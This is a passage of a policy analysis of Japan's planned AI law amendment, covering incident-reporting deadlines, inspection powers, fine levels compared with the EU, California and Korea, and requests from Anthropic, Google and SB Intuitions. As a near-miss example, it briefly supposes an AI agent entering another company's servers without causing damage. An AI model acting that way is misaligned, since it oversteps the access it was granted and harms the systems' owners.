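The outline sets no deadline for reporting an incident, but it cites California's usual limit of 15 days and the 72-hour limit in laws that New York and Illinois plan to apply from 2027. In the invented incident, the developer finds the evidence on 3 March, so it would have until 18 March under California's rule or 6 March under a 72-hour limit.

California's law also sets a shorter limit of 24 hours for developers to tell an authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Japan could copy this by requiring a brief warning first and a full explanation later. Officials dealing with an attack on hospitals, for example, need to know quickly which tool the attackers used, but can wait longer to learn why its safeguards failed.

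Reports also differ on whether officials would be able to enter a company's premises. The newspaper Nikkei reported that they might inspect companies with weak safeguards. According to Infobae, under the text presented on 27 November, the government would consider whether it needs this power and, if so, limit it and protect trade secrets.

Without inspections, officials would have to trust the documents a company chose to send. The developer in the hospital attack case, for example, might answer the 20 March demand on time but leave out its worst test results. A penalty for false or incomplete answers would discourage this, but officials would still need a way to discover the omission, such as an inspection, a whistleblower or the safety institute's own tests.

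### The size of the penalty

Nikkei reported that fines could reach 100 million yen, about $627,000. The outline gives no amount and says the government should use other Japanese digital laws as a reference. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) also describes prison terms of up to a year for individuals. Other accounts of the outline do not mention prison, and the 18 November version did not specify the kind of penalty.

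Both figures are plausible because they match penalties in existing Japanese laws. Under the Personal Information Protection Act, a company that disobeys the regulator's order faces a fine of up to 100 million yen, and an individual faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen. The Information Distribution Platform Act, which requires large social networks to respond to requests to remove harmful posts, has the same maximum penalties for disobeying an order.

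These are criminal fines, so they require a prosecutor and a court. If the AI amendment follows the same pattern, Japanese officials, unlike Korea's science ministry, could not impose the fine themselves.

Under the privacy law, a company that refuses to give the regulator a report, or gives a false one, faces a fine of only 500,000 yen (about $3,100), 200 times less than the fine for disobeying an order. If the amendment copied this difference, the developer in the invented incident would risk far less by hiding its test results than by disobeying an order. Officials need those results to write the order, so the bill should set similar penalties for both.

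Other Japanese laws allow larger charges against large companies. The law on competition in smartphone software, which mainly affects Apple and Google, allows a surcharge of 20 percent of the relevant sales in Japan. In April 2026, the Cabinet submitted a bill to add surcharges to the privacy law. Jiji Press reported that companies had been able to keep what they earned from a violation if they stopped after a recommendation or order. In serious, repeated cases, the bill would make them pay back roughly the profit from the violation.

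The AI outline has the same weakness that this privacy bill is meant to fix. A developer could save money by releasing a chatbot with weak safeguards, wait for an official order, and then comply while keeping the money it saved.

The working group's papers also list foreign penalties. The table compares the EU and California with the Japanese proposal.

| | European Union | California | Japan's proposal |
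|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Undecided; 100 million yen reported |
| What the penalty covers | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, or refusing information or access to a model | Failing to publish or file required documents, making false statements, not reporting incidents, or breaking the company's own safety framework | Ignoring a demand for information or an order |

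The papers' figures match Article 101 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which limits fines to $1 million and applies them only to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's law exceeds that limit for later violations, allowing up to $3 million.

For a developer with annual revenue of $662 million, the size used in the Korean example, the EU's maximum would be:

3% × $662 million ≈ $19.9 million

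That is about 32 times the 100 million yen fine reported for Japan, an amount the developer would earn in a little over eight hours. The reported fine is about 31 times Korea's maximum. For a company with Alphabet's 2024 revenue, the European maximum would exceed $10 billion, and the Japanese fine would equal less than a minute's revenue.

The penalties differ in timing as well as size. The EU and California can penalise a developer for breaking a safety rule or failing to report without first ordering it to comply. Under Japan's plan, a company that had broken its duty would get another chance to comply before being penalised.

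### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the Japanese arms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office kept the papers from OpenAI and Sakana AI confidential, so the public cannot compare the outline with the requests of OpenAI, one of the companies most likely to fall under it.

Anthropic called voluntary efforts by developers "insufficient" and supported government oversight of only those with the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties before a company offers its AI. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank group company, was mainly concerned about confidential information and foreign competitors.

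| Company | Request | The working group's position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limit the rules to the most advanced developers | Largely agrees |
| Anthropic | Require risk reports every six months | Does not include them among the five elements |
| Anthropic | Let one evaluation and one report satisfy several countries | Wants consistency with foreign rules |
| Google | Require incident reports mainly for serious harm that has actually occurred in Japan | Also wants reports of concrete risks |
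| Google | Avoid duplicating existing reports on cyber incidents | Agrees |
| Google | Apply safety standards to all companies, regardless of size, origin or open weights | Includes foreign services, but only above a certain capability and level of use |
| SB Intuitions | Demand only necessary information and protect trade secrets | Agrees to consider confidentiality |
| SB Intuitions | Apply the rules equally to foreign services | Agrees |

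Anthropic asked for more regulation on regular reports than the group proposed. Such a rule might add little work for Anthropic if it could reuse reports it already writes for other governments, and it could burden competitors that write none. The idea is still good, because reports every six months would let officials ask informed questions before an incident. Under the outline, they would mostly get information once a provider has found a danger or they already suspect one.

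Google asked for incident reports to be limited to actual harm. This would spare officials many reports about minor problems, but it would remove one of the outline's main advantages, because officials would not hear about near misses, such as an AI agent entering another company's servers and leaving before causing damage.

Anthropic also wanted its reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, the voluntary G7 scheme, to count towards any legal duty. This would save work if the reports contained what Japanese officials needed. Officials should still be able to ask for more, because a company writes its Hiroshima report for publication and has no reason to include its most embarrassing results.

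### The case for caution

Several members of the working group worried that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. Business groups have made similar arguments about other laws. In June, the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE, 2026) warned that unclear rules on the proposed privacy surcharges could excessively discourage economic activity.

The working group accepted much of this. It wrote that regulating AI development and use as such was not appropriate, and that Japan's basic policy of promoting AI to strengthen its competitiveness did not need to change. It also promised clear criteria and as little duplicate paperwork as possible.

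Uncertainty burdens companies, and the missing threshold adds to it. A Japanese start-up that adapts a powerful model cannot yet know whether it will have to report to the government. But this is a reason to define clearly which companies are covered, and a fine would be unlikely to surprise the start-up because it would first receive a demand or a recommendation. Most companies that use AI would have no new duties.

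Members also feared that the burden would fall on Japanese companies if officials could not enforce the law abroad. Including foreign services in the text does not solve this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have Japanese arms that can receive a letter, but other foreign developers may not, and accounts of the outline don't mention a duty to appoint a representative like Korea's. Adding one would be a fairly easy way to address the complaint.

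The power to demand an answer would let Japan ask developers directly about harm in Japan, and a cooperative company would lose little from it. One could argue that Japan should wait, because American and European rules already make the largest developers improve their safeguards for everyone, and Japan did benefit from foreign pressure on Grok. But a California incident report goes to California officials, who have no particular reason to look for harm to a hospital in Osaka. Without its own power to demand answers, Japan would have to hope that those officials or the developer passed the information on.

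SBS reported that the government aims to settle the outline of the reform by the end of 2026 and will work out the details with the ruling parties. The Diet could still change the threshold, the penalties or the sequence of orders.
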